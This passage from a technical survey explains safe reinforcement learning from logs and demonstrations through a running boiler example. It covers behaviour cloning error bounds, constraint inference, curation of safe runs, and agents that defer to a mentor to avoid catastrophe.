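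That is a strong benchmark result, but it comes from data containing both safe and unsafe runs. In the boiler's log every recorded state has a hazard of −1, so the network learns that High is as safe as Low. Recording some bursts might not be enough either, because the network learns an average over the recorded outcomes of an action. If the log contained thousands of uses of High and one in 100 ended in a burst, the estimate for High would be about −0.74, which still counts as safe. With γ = 0.99, an action has to cause a violation in about 3.9% of its uses before the estimate rises above zero. This hardly matters in a simulator without much randomness, but a boiler's owner would want a far higher hazard than 25 for a burst. For the estimate to rise above zero at a failure rate of one in 100,000, the hazard would have to be at least about 100,000, and the log would have to contain such a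 failure.

Engineers can attach costs to warning signs instead of waiting for a burst. Suppose the pressure alarm had sounded during three of the five uses of High, and never during Low or Medium. With a cost of 1 per alarm, O3SRL would prefer Medium to High at any price above about 1.33, and Keswani and colleagues' hazard estimate for High would be well above zero. Five records would then be enough to steer both methods away from High, provided the alarm sounds before the boiler bursts.

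## Imitating demonstrations, with and without safety constraints

Unlike the offline methods above, which learn from recorded rewards, imitation needs only a record of what a demonstrator did in each situation. Its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, which copies the recorded actions and which TD3+BC combines with a value estimate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe two versions. The basic one picks the candidate policy that disagrees with the record on the fewest decisions. The other minimises the log loss, the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over the recorded decisions, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to an action the demonstrator took.

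Minimizing the number of disagreements with the boiler's log produces a policy that always chooses Low. Minimizing the log loss reproduces the recorded frequencies, so the copy is the same as the baseline and has the same low burst rate. Neither version uses the reward of 2.0 that misled Basic RL, so imitation looks like the safest way to use the log. This is partly because the example has only one situation, so the copy can't reach one that is missing from the log.

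### How small errors compound

Suppose the boiler also has a pressure gauge, and the operators always act before the pressure leaves its normal band, so the log contains no decisions from outside it. If the copy fires slightly too hard once, the pressure may leave the band, and from then on the copy is guessing. Each bad guess can push the pressure further outside the band. This is called *compounding error*, and it can make the copy unsafe even when the operators it imitates are safe.

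*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on how much a learned copy's errors can add to the demonstrator's total cost. The bound assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation, and that each of T steps has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations the demonstrator reaches, averaged over the T steps. The argument has three steps.

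1. Until its first mistake, the copy meets the same situations as the demonstrator. The chance that it ever makes a mistake is therefore at most the sum of the error rates at the T steps, which is Tε.
2. After the first mistake, ε gives no information about what the copy does. At worst it pays a cost of 1 at every remaining step while the demonstrator would have paid nothing, which adds up to at most T.
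3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of ever departing from the demonstrator is at most 10%, and the bound on the extra cost is 10. If each mistake cost one unit and the copy then returned to the demonstrator's path, the extra cost would be at most Tε = 0.1. The copy's extra cost reaches the full 10 if all its mistakes happen on the first step, and is about 5 if they are spread evenly over the run. Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell found an environment with three states in which the cost grows with T².

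For catastrophes, the 10% figure is more useful. If the demonstrator never bursts the boiler, the copy can burst it only after departing from the demonstrator, so the chance of a burst in 100 steps is also at most 10%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require an ε of one in 100 million. By the rule of three, supporting an ε that small at the 95% confidence level requires about 300 million independent held-out decisions with no mismatches, and even ε = 0.001 requires about 3,000.

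### Corrections in the learner's own situations

An obvious remedy is to find out what the demonstrator would do in the situations the copy gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In outline:

1. Train a first policy on the demonstrations.
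2. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action would have been right in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The final policy has then learned from the kinds of situation its own mistakes lead to. The benefit depends on what Foster and colleagues call recoverability. Let μ be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The policy's total extra cost is at most μTε, where ε is now the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. With μ = 1, the example's bound falls from 10 to 0.1.

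By contrast, no operator can undo a boiler burst, so μ may be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε. DAgger's advantage is greatest when mistakes are easy to correct, which by definition excludes catastrophes.

Step 2 also lets an imperfect policy control the plant. If the first copy has a 10% chance of leaving the demonstrated situations in each run, twenty training runs will include two departures on average. The operator's answers improve the next policy but don't protect the boiler during the current run. The next section covers methods that let the operator take over during a run.

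### Whether longer runs make copying worse

Foster and colleagues found that much of the dependence on T comes from measuring error one step at a time, as in the classical argument, and adding it up over T steps. They measure error over whole runs instead. The copy and the demonstrator are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The demonstrator's runs are therefore enough to estimate this chance, and training the copy on n of them with the log loss reduces it roughly in proportion to 1/n, however long each run is.

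For a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is among the candidates, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(demonstrator) − ρ(copy) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here ρ is the expected total reward of a run, R is the largest possible total, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. T doesn't appear explicitly, but R and |Π| can depend on it. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T. |Π| also grows with T if the copy uses a separate rule for each time step, because each extra step multiplies the number of candidates.

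The demonstrations contain no rewards, so the bound holds for any reward with the same range. If the reward is 1 for a run without a burst and 0 for a run with one, then R is 1, and the bound limits how much more likely the copy is than the demonstrator to burst the boiler during a run. If the gauge has ten pressure bands and the boiler has its usual four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies, and with δ = 0.05 the limit is about 140/n. Reducing it to 1% takes 14,000 runs, and reducing it to one in a million takes 140 million. The boiler's log has only 100 runs of 100 decisions, so the limit is about 1.4, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

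The boiler's operators are also not deterministic, and with such demonstrators the loss shrinks only with 1/√n. If every step can earn up to 1, the number of runs needed can then grow with T² again. Foster and colleagues show that no imitation method avoids this in the worst case, even one that can query the demonstrator. In their experiments, which used trained policies as demonstrators, longer runs did not make the copies worse on either a simulated walking robot or an Atari game.

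Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about continuous actions, such as setting the position of a fuel valve. The bounds above count a step as correct only if the copy matches the demonstrator exactly. That is reasonable when the choice is among four buttons, but a copied valve position may always be within a tenth of a per cent of the demonstrator's and never equal to it. Every step then counts as a mistake, which makes the bounds uninformative.

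The natural alternative is to measure the distance between the two valve positions and hope that small differences have small effects. Simchowitz and colleagues study a learner that doesn't know the dynamics, but they make other assumptions that seem to guarantee small effects. The demonstrator is deterministic and responds smoothly to the state. The system is exponentially stable, meaning the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at every step, both under the demonstrator's control and when the controls stay at zero.

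Even so, they construct systems in which small errors grow exponentially. The result covers every learner that produces a smooth policy, either deterministic or with random noise that doesn't depend on the state. In the worst case, the learner's error over T steps of operation is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the demonstrator's data, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 300. The proof also holds when the learner knows the cost function, so it applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as to cloning.

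A simplified example shows the mechanism. Let x be the deviation from the demonstrated path, and suppose it changes according to

x_next = ±1.1x + u

where u is the control and the learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. For small deviations, a smooth policy that does nothing on the demonstrated path is approximately u = kx. Each step then multiplies x by k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, depending on the sign, and whatever k is, at least one of these has a size of 1.1 or more. At that rate a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 14 in 100 steps. The demonstrations can't reveal the sign because the demonstrator never deviates.

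This toy system is unstable without control. In the construction behind the main theorem, leaving the controls at zero would be safe but would not reproduce what the demonstrator does. The data fit two possible systems, and a smooth policy that matches the demonstrator where there are data makes at least one of them unstable. In simulations of such a system, the learned policy's error when it was in control rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so an engineer who used held-out error to decide when to stop training would not have detected the problem. Random control inputs did better than every learned policy.

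The two papers' results are compatible because their assumptions differ. Foster and colleagues allow any dynamics but require that the learner be able to match the demonstrator exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues allow approximate matches and stable dynamics, but consider the worst case and restrict what kind of policy the learner may produce. Exponential error growth is possible with continuous actions but not inevitable, since the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' tests also had continuous actions and longer runs did no harm. Rounding the valve setting to a few positions doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding error can grow in the same way.

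A learner can avoid this result in several ways. If it knows the dynamics, it can consider only policies that keep the system stable. It can also use *action chunking*, which commits to a short sequence of actions before checking the state again, so that a stable system damps errors in the meantime. More varied demonstrations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and exploratory data as remedies. Both have drawbacks on a boiler, because a controller partway through a chunk does not respond to the pressure gauge, and collecting exploratory data may require operators to disturb the plant on purpose and then recover. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can double at every step if the system may be unstable without control, as when pressure runs away unless someone corrects it. In that case,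 no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid the growth in general.

### Inferring what the demonstrators avoided

Cloning reproduces the demonstrators' choices but not the rules behind them. *Constraint inference* tries to recover those rules. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) proposed an early method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. It starts with safe demonstrations of tasks whose costs and dynamics are known, then searches for trajectories that complete the same task at a lower cost. A demonstrator trying to minimise cost would have taken such a trajectory if it were allowed, so the method treats it as unsafe. Because the method calculates its unsafe examples, it needs no recorded accidents.

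With this reasoning, we can infer from the boiler's log that High may be forbidden, which none of the earlier methods allowed. High earns twice as much as Low, yet the operators almost never use it. If they know their job and care about the reward, there is probably a rule against it. Unfortunately, the same argument also suggests a rule against Medium, which is harmless and earns more than Low, because the operators choose it only one time in ten.

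In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) describe this as the typical failure of constraint inference, which tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. They reduce it by combining demonstrations of different tasks that share the same safety rules. For example, if the operators fire at Medium all night when the load is heavy, no general rule can forbid Medium. Their method also needs only safe demonstrations, but it works better when those are more varied.

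### Mixtures of safe behaviour

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume several demonstrated policies that are all safe but may pursue different, unknown rewards. They do not guess why the demonstrators held back. Each policy has feature totals f(π), the expected discounted amounts of things such as speeding or firing at Medium. Each unknown safety rule assigns a fixed cost per unit of each feature and limits the expected total cost J(π) to at most ξ.

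Under these assumptions, a mixture of safe policies is safe. Suppose the feature totals of a new policy π lie between those of two demonstrated policies:

f(π) = λf(π₁) + (1 − λ)f(π₂), with λ between 0 and 1

Since cost is proportional to the features, the same holds for costs:

J(π) = λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂) ≤ λξ + (1 − λ)ξ = ξ

The argument holds for every rule at once, even if the learner knows none of them. The *safe set* therefore contains every policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated totals, and a standard constrained method can search it for the best policy.

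Here, randomly choosing which demonstrator to follow at the start of a run produces a mixture, but averaging the demonstrators' actions generally doesn't. If one demonstrator safely passes an obstacle on the left and another safely passes it on the right, averaging their actions steers straight into it.

Suppose one boiler crew never uses Medium, another uses it for 20% of decisions, and neither uses High or Vent. With γ = 0.99, their discounted totals for Medium are 0 and 20, and every policy with a total between 0 and 20 is in the safe set. A policy with a total of 21 is not, because there might be a rule that limits the total to 20. Both crews could be behaving sensibly and safely under that rule, the second by earning as much as it is allowed to and the first by saving fuel. Lindner and colleagues prove in general that, for any policy outside the set, some combination of rewards and rules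 makes all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. No policy outside the set can be certified as safe without further information, even though many may be harmless, as always choosing Medium is.

This makes the method conservative. The best policy in the boiler's safe set is the second crew's, which earns 1.04 per decision. Whenever the reward depends linearly on the same features, no mixture of the demonstrations earns more than the best single one. A later section covers how far a learner can outperform its demonstrators.

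The approach is more useful when the task or environment changes, because the inferred limits apply to features rather than particular policies. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned limits from cars turning left and right at a junction and then applied them to driving straight on. They also applied limits learned among defensive drivers to a junction with aggressive drivers. The resulting policies stayed safe in all their tests and achieved high returns with about 200 demonstrations. When the optimiser couldn't find a policy within the limits, the car waited before the junction.

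They compared this with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the demonstrations optimal. The resulting policies usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. One reason is that such a reward can make unsafe behavior optimal too. In the boiler example, the second crew's 80–20 split is optimal only if the reward values Low and Medium equally. Always choosing Medium is then also optimal, even though it far exceeds the limit of 20.

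The method doesn't need examples of unsafe behaviour, but its user must know that the demonstrations are safe and which features matter. The expected totals also don't include timing. Twenty uses of Medium in a row can have the same total as twenty scattered ones, so a policy could be in the safe set and still overheat the boiler.

### Learning from runs marked as bad

Some operators do have records of things going wrong. *Offline safe imitation learning*, or OSIL (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), is a method for using them. It starts with two sets of trajectories, neither of which has recorded rewards or costs. The large set contains successful runs with varying amounts of unsafe behaviour. The small set contains "non-preferred" runs, which were successful but clearly unsafe, such as drives in which someone ran a red light.

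The method first trains a cost model that gives each recorded situation and action a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total score of a non-preferred segment above that of a segment from the large set, and encourages the model to represent nearby moments in the same run similarly. A second network then estimates Q_c, the long-term cost of an action according to these scores. Finally, the policy minimises

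E[−log π(a | s)] + α × E[Q_c(s₀, π(s₀))]

where s₀ is a recorded situation. The first term is ordinary cloning of the large set. The second steers the policy away from behaviour that resembles the bad runs, with a weight α that rises when the policy's actions look costlier than the recorded ones. The formula resembles TD3+BC, with a learned cost in place of the reward.

On six simulated tasks from DSRL, OSIL was about as safe as a constrained method that had access to the true rewards and costs. As Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of non-preferred runs from 50 to 5 in one navigation task, OSIL's performance gradually declined but stayed ahead of the other imitation methods. They prove a lower bound on the policy's return but no comparable bound for its safety. Their original problem includes a cost budget, but the final training formula doesn't adjust α to meet it.

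OSIL needs examples of unsafe behaviour. For the boiler, five runs that ended in a burst might be enough to identify High, since it would appear in all five but in at most 5% of ordinary runs. But at the operators' rate of one burst per 200,000 decisions, collecting five would take about a million decisions. Near misses, or accident records from similar plants, would be a better source.

### Copying only the safe runs

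Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, clean the demonstration data before using it for behavior cloning. People judge which of two short clips looks safer and, for a small sample of runs, whether the whole run exceeded a cost budget, so the method doesn't need a cost for every step.

1. Train a network on the comparisons to give each state a safety value.
2. Score each run by the average value of its states.
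3. Draw 200 runs at random and label each as within or over budget.
4. Starting with the top 15% of runs by score, use the labels to test whether more than a fraction α of the selected runs are unsafe. If the selection passes, test a larger one, and stop at the first failure.
5. Clone the last selection that passed. If none did, report that there is no certificate and clone a cautious selection anyway.

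The guarantee is that a selection with more than a fraction α of unsafe runs is certified with probability at most δ. In the main experiments α was 0.25 and δ was 0.1, so a certified training set could be one-quarter unsafe. The limit is this loose partly because few labelled runs fall in the selection. About 30 of the 200 labelled runs are in the top 15%, and a selection passes with up to about four unsafe runs among them. With α = 0.05, certification would require about 45 labelled runs in the selection, all of them safe, and no task in the experiments was certified at that level. With α = 0.01, it would require about 230, or some 1,500 labels altogether.

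The guarantee also doesn't mean that a given certificate is 90% likely to be correct. On one walking task, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. Because certificates were so rare, the overall probability of a false one was still far below 10%. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend estimating how often the procedure would certify and reporting that rate with the certificate.

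The certificate applies to the training set, not to the policy trained on it. The policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks, although only four tasks received a certificate. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. A comparison method that cloned only runs truly within budget still produced policies that exceeded the budget on three tasks. This is direct evidence that imitating safe demonstrations can produce an unsafe policy, even when the labels contain no errors.

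Haroon and Fleming select whole runs because weighting individual steps can break up safe behaviour. They illustrate this with a corridor of T steps. At every step the agent chooses a safe or a risky action, and a run is safe only if it contains no risky action. An expert who always acts safely produced a fraction q of the data. The other runs come from someone who acts safely with probability p at each step. The state records only the position in the corridor, so a copy can't tell whose run it is continuing. It learns the average chance of a safe action,

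p̄ = q + (1 − q)p

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the chance p̄ that a single step is safe is 0.76, and the chance that all T steps of a run are safe is 0.76^T. Weighting safe steps W times as heavily as risky ones raises the chance per step to p̄W / (p̄W + 1 − p̄), but the chance for the whole run still falls with every extra step.

| What the learner copies | Safe run, T = 10 | Safe run, T = 100 | Safe run, T = 1,000 |
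|---|---|---|---|
| All steps equally | 6.4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Safe steps weighted 20 times | 85.5% | 20.9% | almost 0 |
| Safe steps weighted 400 times | 99.2% | 92.4% | 45.4% |
| Only completely safe runs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To keep the chance of a safe run at 99%, W must be about 3,100 for runs of 100 steps and about 31,000 for runs of 1,000. Cloning only the safe runs works at any length, as long as the data contain at least one safe run.

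The example supports selecting runs more strongly than it supports the complete method. A learner that knew which steps were risky could delete them all, which would also work here. Since every run passes through the same positions, a safety value based only on states would give all runs the same score, so steps 1 and 2 of the method couldn't find the safe ones. This is less of a problem in real tasks, because risky actions usually lead to different states.

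The method needs some unsafe behaviour in the data to learn from the comparisons which behaviour is unsafe, but nobody has to collect the unsafe runs separately. On the boiler's clean record, every label would be "within budget", and with enough labelled runs the selection would be certified whether or not it contained High. An optional extra step, which keeps the half of a certified selection with the highest returns, would favour runs that contain High, since one use of High adds as much to the return as five uses of Medium. But keeping half of the runs can at most double an action's share of the data, so the copy would still use High at most once in 1,000 decisions and burst the boiler at most once in 100,000.

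## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A learner can also ask for help during a run, whereas DAgger collects the operators' corrections afterwards. The learner acts alone where it has enough evidence. Elsewhere, a *mentor* (a trusted person or policy) takes the action or advises on it. The learner must recognise when it has too little evidence, but it must not ask so often that letting it run the boiler saves the mentor no work.

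### Admitting ignorance

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set a strict standard for such a learner. It starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is true. At each step it receives an input and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", after which it sees the output. The standard has two parts:

- with probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the whole run is within ε of the truth;
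- the number of "I don't know" answers never exceeds a fixed bound.

A run fails if even one prediction is bad. This standard requires no assumptions about where the inputs come from, so it suits a controller whose actions affect the situations it encounters.

If there are finitely many rules and no noise, the learner can keep every rule that fits the outputs so far and predict only when they all agree. When they disagree, it says "I don't know", and the output it then sees eliminates at least one rule. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too, and the owner doesn't know who either of them is. Ten patrons can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times before predicting every fight correctly.

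Li and colleagues meant the method for exploration algorithms, which treat unknown options as promising and try them to find out. An algorithm controlling a boiler should instead ask the mentor when the method returns "I don't know".

The value of asking a mentor depends on what the mentor knows. If the mentor can only report the outcome of one more trial each time, estimating a burst rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence can take about 1.8 million answers, from ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. An engineer who knows the boiler's pressure rating could resolve the question with a single answer.

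Forbidding every mistake can also force a learner to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose High is safe only when an unknown subset of 40 yes-or-no conditions all hold. A learner that answers "unsafe" whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, all of them needless caution, which loses some output but never destroys a boiler. A learner that may never be wrong can need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2²⁰, or a million, times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study learners that are allowed some mistakes so that they can say "I don't know" less often. That trade seems good for a boiler as long as the permitted mistakes are all cautious ones.

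### Why a learner should not have to try everything

An untried action may be dangerous, but it may also be the best one available. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows what happens to an agent that can never rule out the second possibility. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, the gap between its expected return and the best return available from its current position shrinks to zero, so an agent stuck in an inescapable trap meets the standard automatically. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent, Inq, exists.

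The argument has three premises:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal, so it can't rule out any computable environment in advance.
- In the true environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.
- Destruction stays within reach. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a certain short plan would destroy the agent with probability at least p, for some p above zero.

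The conclusion follows in four steps.

1. Suppose the agent tries the plan n times and never again.
2. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the plan's next trial, and then gives maximal reward forever.
3. The agent has no evidence to tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same in both. In the other one it passes up maximal reward forever, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do.
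4. The agent therefore tries the plan infinitely often. Its chance of surviving k separate attempts is at most (1 − p)^k, which goes to zero.

If a burst is beyond repair, firing at High is such a plan, with p = 0.01. The agent can escape only if it has lost every means of destroying itself, which makes the third premise false. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", since a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself.

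The argument gives no timescale, and few engineers would want an agent that satisfies its first premise. An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs doesn't satisfy it, and may stop exploring once a payoff seems too unlikely to make exploring worthwhile. This is a reason to seek a more modest guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues propose matching a mentor's performance.

The agent Mentee explores only by letting a mentor act, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, its expected return is at least as high as the mentor's.

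They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps that subtracted 30 units of reward per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, which would be about four questions an hour at one decision a minute. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, since only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were. The proof also doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because it can still walk into a trap when acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

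### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that remaining danger. Their agent gives a probability to each of many models of the world and of the mentor, and updates these as it observes more. At each step it does the following:

1. Keep the most probable world models until their total probability exceeds β, say 95%.
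2. Score every plan by its expected return in whichever of these models is worst for it, and find the plan with the highest score.
3. Draw one world model and one mentor model at random according to their probabilities, and calculate what the mentor would earn in that world.
4. If this exceeds the best plan's score by more than a random positive margin, or if every plan scores zero, let the mentor act. Otherwise follow the best plan.

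Suppose the boiler's learner considers two models equally likely at first. In one, High is harmless. In the other, each use of High has a 1% chance of destroying the boiler, after which the learner earns nothing. After five uses of High without damage, the dangerous model still has a probability of 48.7%, so the learner keeps it. With γ = 0.99, always choosing High is worth 200 in the harmless model but only 99.5 in the dangerous one. Always choosing Medium is worth 120 in both, so the learner chooses Medium.

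The learner would drop the dangerous model after 293 clean uses of High with β at 95%, or after 1,375 with β at 99.9999%. This evidence hardly accumulates, because the operators use High only once in 2,000 decisions and the learner has almost no reason to defer. The mentor's policy is worth only about 102, and the learner already does better alone.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, the agent eventually chooses the larger reward more than half the time. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. They do not establish how long any of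 this takes.

Their safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. For any event E in a broad class, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the initial probability of a model in which the world is as it really is until E happens, and every reward afterwards is zero. The proof turns the heaven argument upside down. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it. Any plan that causes E at once then scores zero, and the agent picks something else or defers. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it.

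However, the required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is one in a million, keeping the probability below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is also intractable for realistic sets of models.

The theorem also protects the boiler only in part. An event here must be fully determined by the history and the chosen action, as "the agent vents steam" is, so chance results of the action don't count. The theorem covers Vent because the operators have never vented. They have fired at High five times, which sets a precedent, so the theorem no longer applies to High. In the example above, the learner avoided High only because one of its models included the danger.

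### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the probabilities over world models and makes survival the objective. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe.

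| Chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step | Chance over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.999995 (the boiler's baseline) | 99.5% |
| 0.9999 | 90.5% |
| 0.999 | 36.8% |
| 0.99 (always High) | 0.004% |

A low average risk per step doesn't ensure a high chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, because that chance is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. Suppose a learner chooses wrongly on √T of its T steps, and each wrong choice carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Over 1,000 steps, it makes about 32 wrong choices and has a 27.5% chance of a catastrophe. Over a million steps, it makes 1,000 wrong choices. Its average risk per step is about 32 times lower, but a catastrophe is almost certain. This learner would still meet the standard used in most learning theory, which requires only that the average loss go to zero.

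Plaut and colleagues define *regret* as the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's. They require both regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question to go to zero as T grows. In practice, one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, so the agent never observes a payoff and learns only from the mentor's actions.

To learn from a limited number of questions, it has to carry answers over from one situation to another. The assumption that permits this is called *local generalisation*:

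|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the payoff and m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x. If the agent is in situation x and does what the mentor did in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

That is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question goes to zero, worst-case regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. A dial running from 0 to 1 and divided into sections illustrates why. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the next.

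With a million steps, 1,000 questions, about 31,600 sections and L = 1, local generalisation limits the risk from each wrong action to one in 63,000. But the agent can ask about at most 3% of the sections and must guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly on nearly half a million steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them is only about 2%.

The positive result therefore needs the mentor's policy to be simpler than this. It must belong to a known class of policies that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. In technical terms, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how freely the policies in a class can vary from one input to the next. The algorithm then works as follows:

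1. Give each candidate policy a weight, and choose one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. On a small random fraction of steps, ask the mentor anyway, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise, see which action the chosen policy recommends, and find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that action. If it is too far away, ask. If not, take the action.

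Step 2 limits the number of mistakes, and step 3 limits how dangerous each one can be. Together they bring the total regret to zero, along with the share of time steps in which the agent asks the mentor a question.

### Irreversible changes and the number of questions

The 2024 definition of regret compares the agent with the mentor only in the situations the agent meets, so an agent that steers the boiler into a state where even the mentor would fail incurs no regret for what follows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by comparing the agent's total expected reward with what the mentor would earn acting separately from the same start. If mistakes may be permanent, an agent with no prior knowledge and nobody to ask can't be guaranteed low regret under this definition, for the same reason that the boiler's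 log can't be used to tell whether venting is safe.

They prove that, with a mentor, both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero, even when actions have permanent effects and no state ever recurs. Local generalisation must now also apply to transitions, so if the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the next state must be nearly the same as if it had asked. The agent then tends to reach the same kinds of state as the mentor and earns about as much reward.

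However, their algorithm never uses the rewards. It learns to reproduce the mentor's choices and, unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, cannot improve on them. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy in which an agent reaches optimal reward in the long run, provided the mentor always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action. That result requires a finite number of states and a finite number of hypotheses about the world.

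The share of steps on which the agent asks a question also falls very slowly when the state has many measurements. For a run of T steps and a state with n measurements, the 2025 bound on this share shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving the bound takes a run 16 times as long with one measurement, and about 4.2 million times as long with ten, which would turn a one-day run into one of about 11,500 years. These are worst-case bounds, and a real plant may well need fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from an existing dataset could reduce the number considerably, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space. A boiler's log could provide such data for ordinary loads, but not for unfamiliar situations.

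### Slow mentors, mistaken mentors and misleading similarity

All these guarantees assume that the mentor responds before the next action is due. An operator who needs two minutes to reach the control room can't help with a pressure surge that lasts ten seconds. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be a known-safe policy instead of a person, and a program can respond at once. But a program written for ordinary loads may be no better prepared for the surge than the learner is. An automatic return to a safe policy, covered in a later section, is also fast but has the same weakness.

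The mentor may also be wrong. Since each guarantee is relative to the mentor, a mentor with a 0.01% chance of catastrophe per step passes on a risk of nearly 10% over 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This is sound advice, but someone still has to show that the mentor is safe, and a record without catastrophes is limited evidence of that, just as it is for a policy.

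A mentor who can act safely may not be able to judge someone else's plan. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions, because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when a learner attempts it. Their mentor therefore takes over the controls instead of approving plans. They concede that if the mentor can reliably recognise risky actions, it is better to let the mentor block those actions and otherwise leave the learner alone, as Saunders and colleagues proposed. Taking over also has a risk, because the learner may hand the operator a boiler in a state that no operator has dealt with before.

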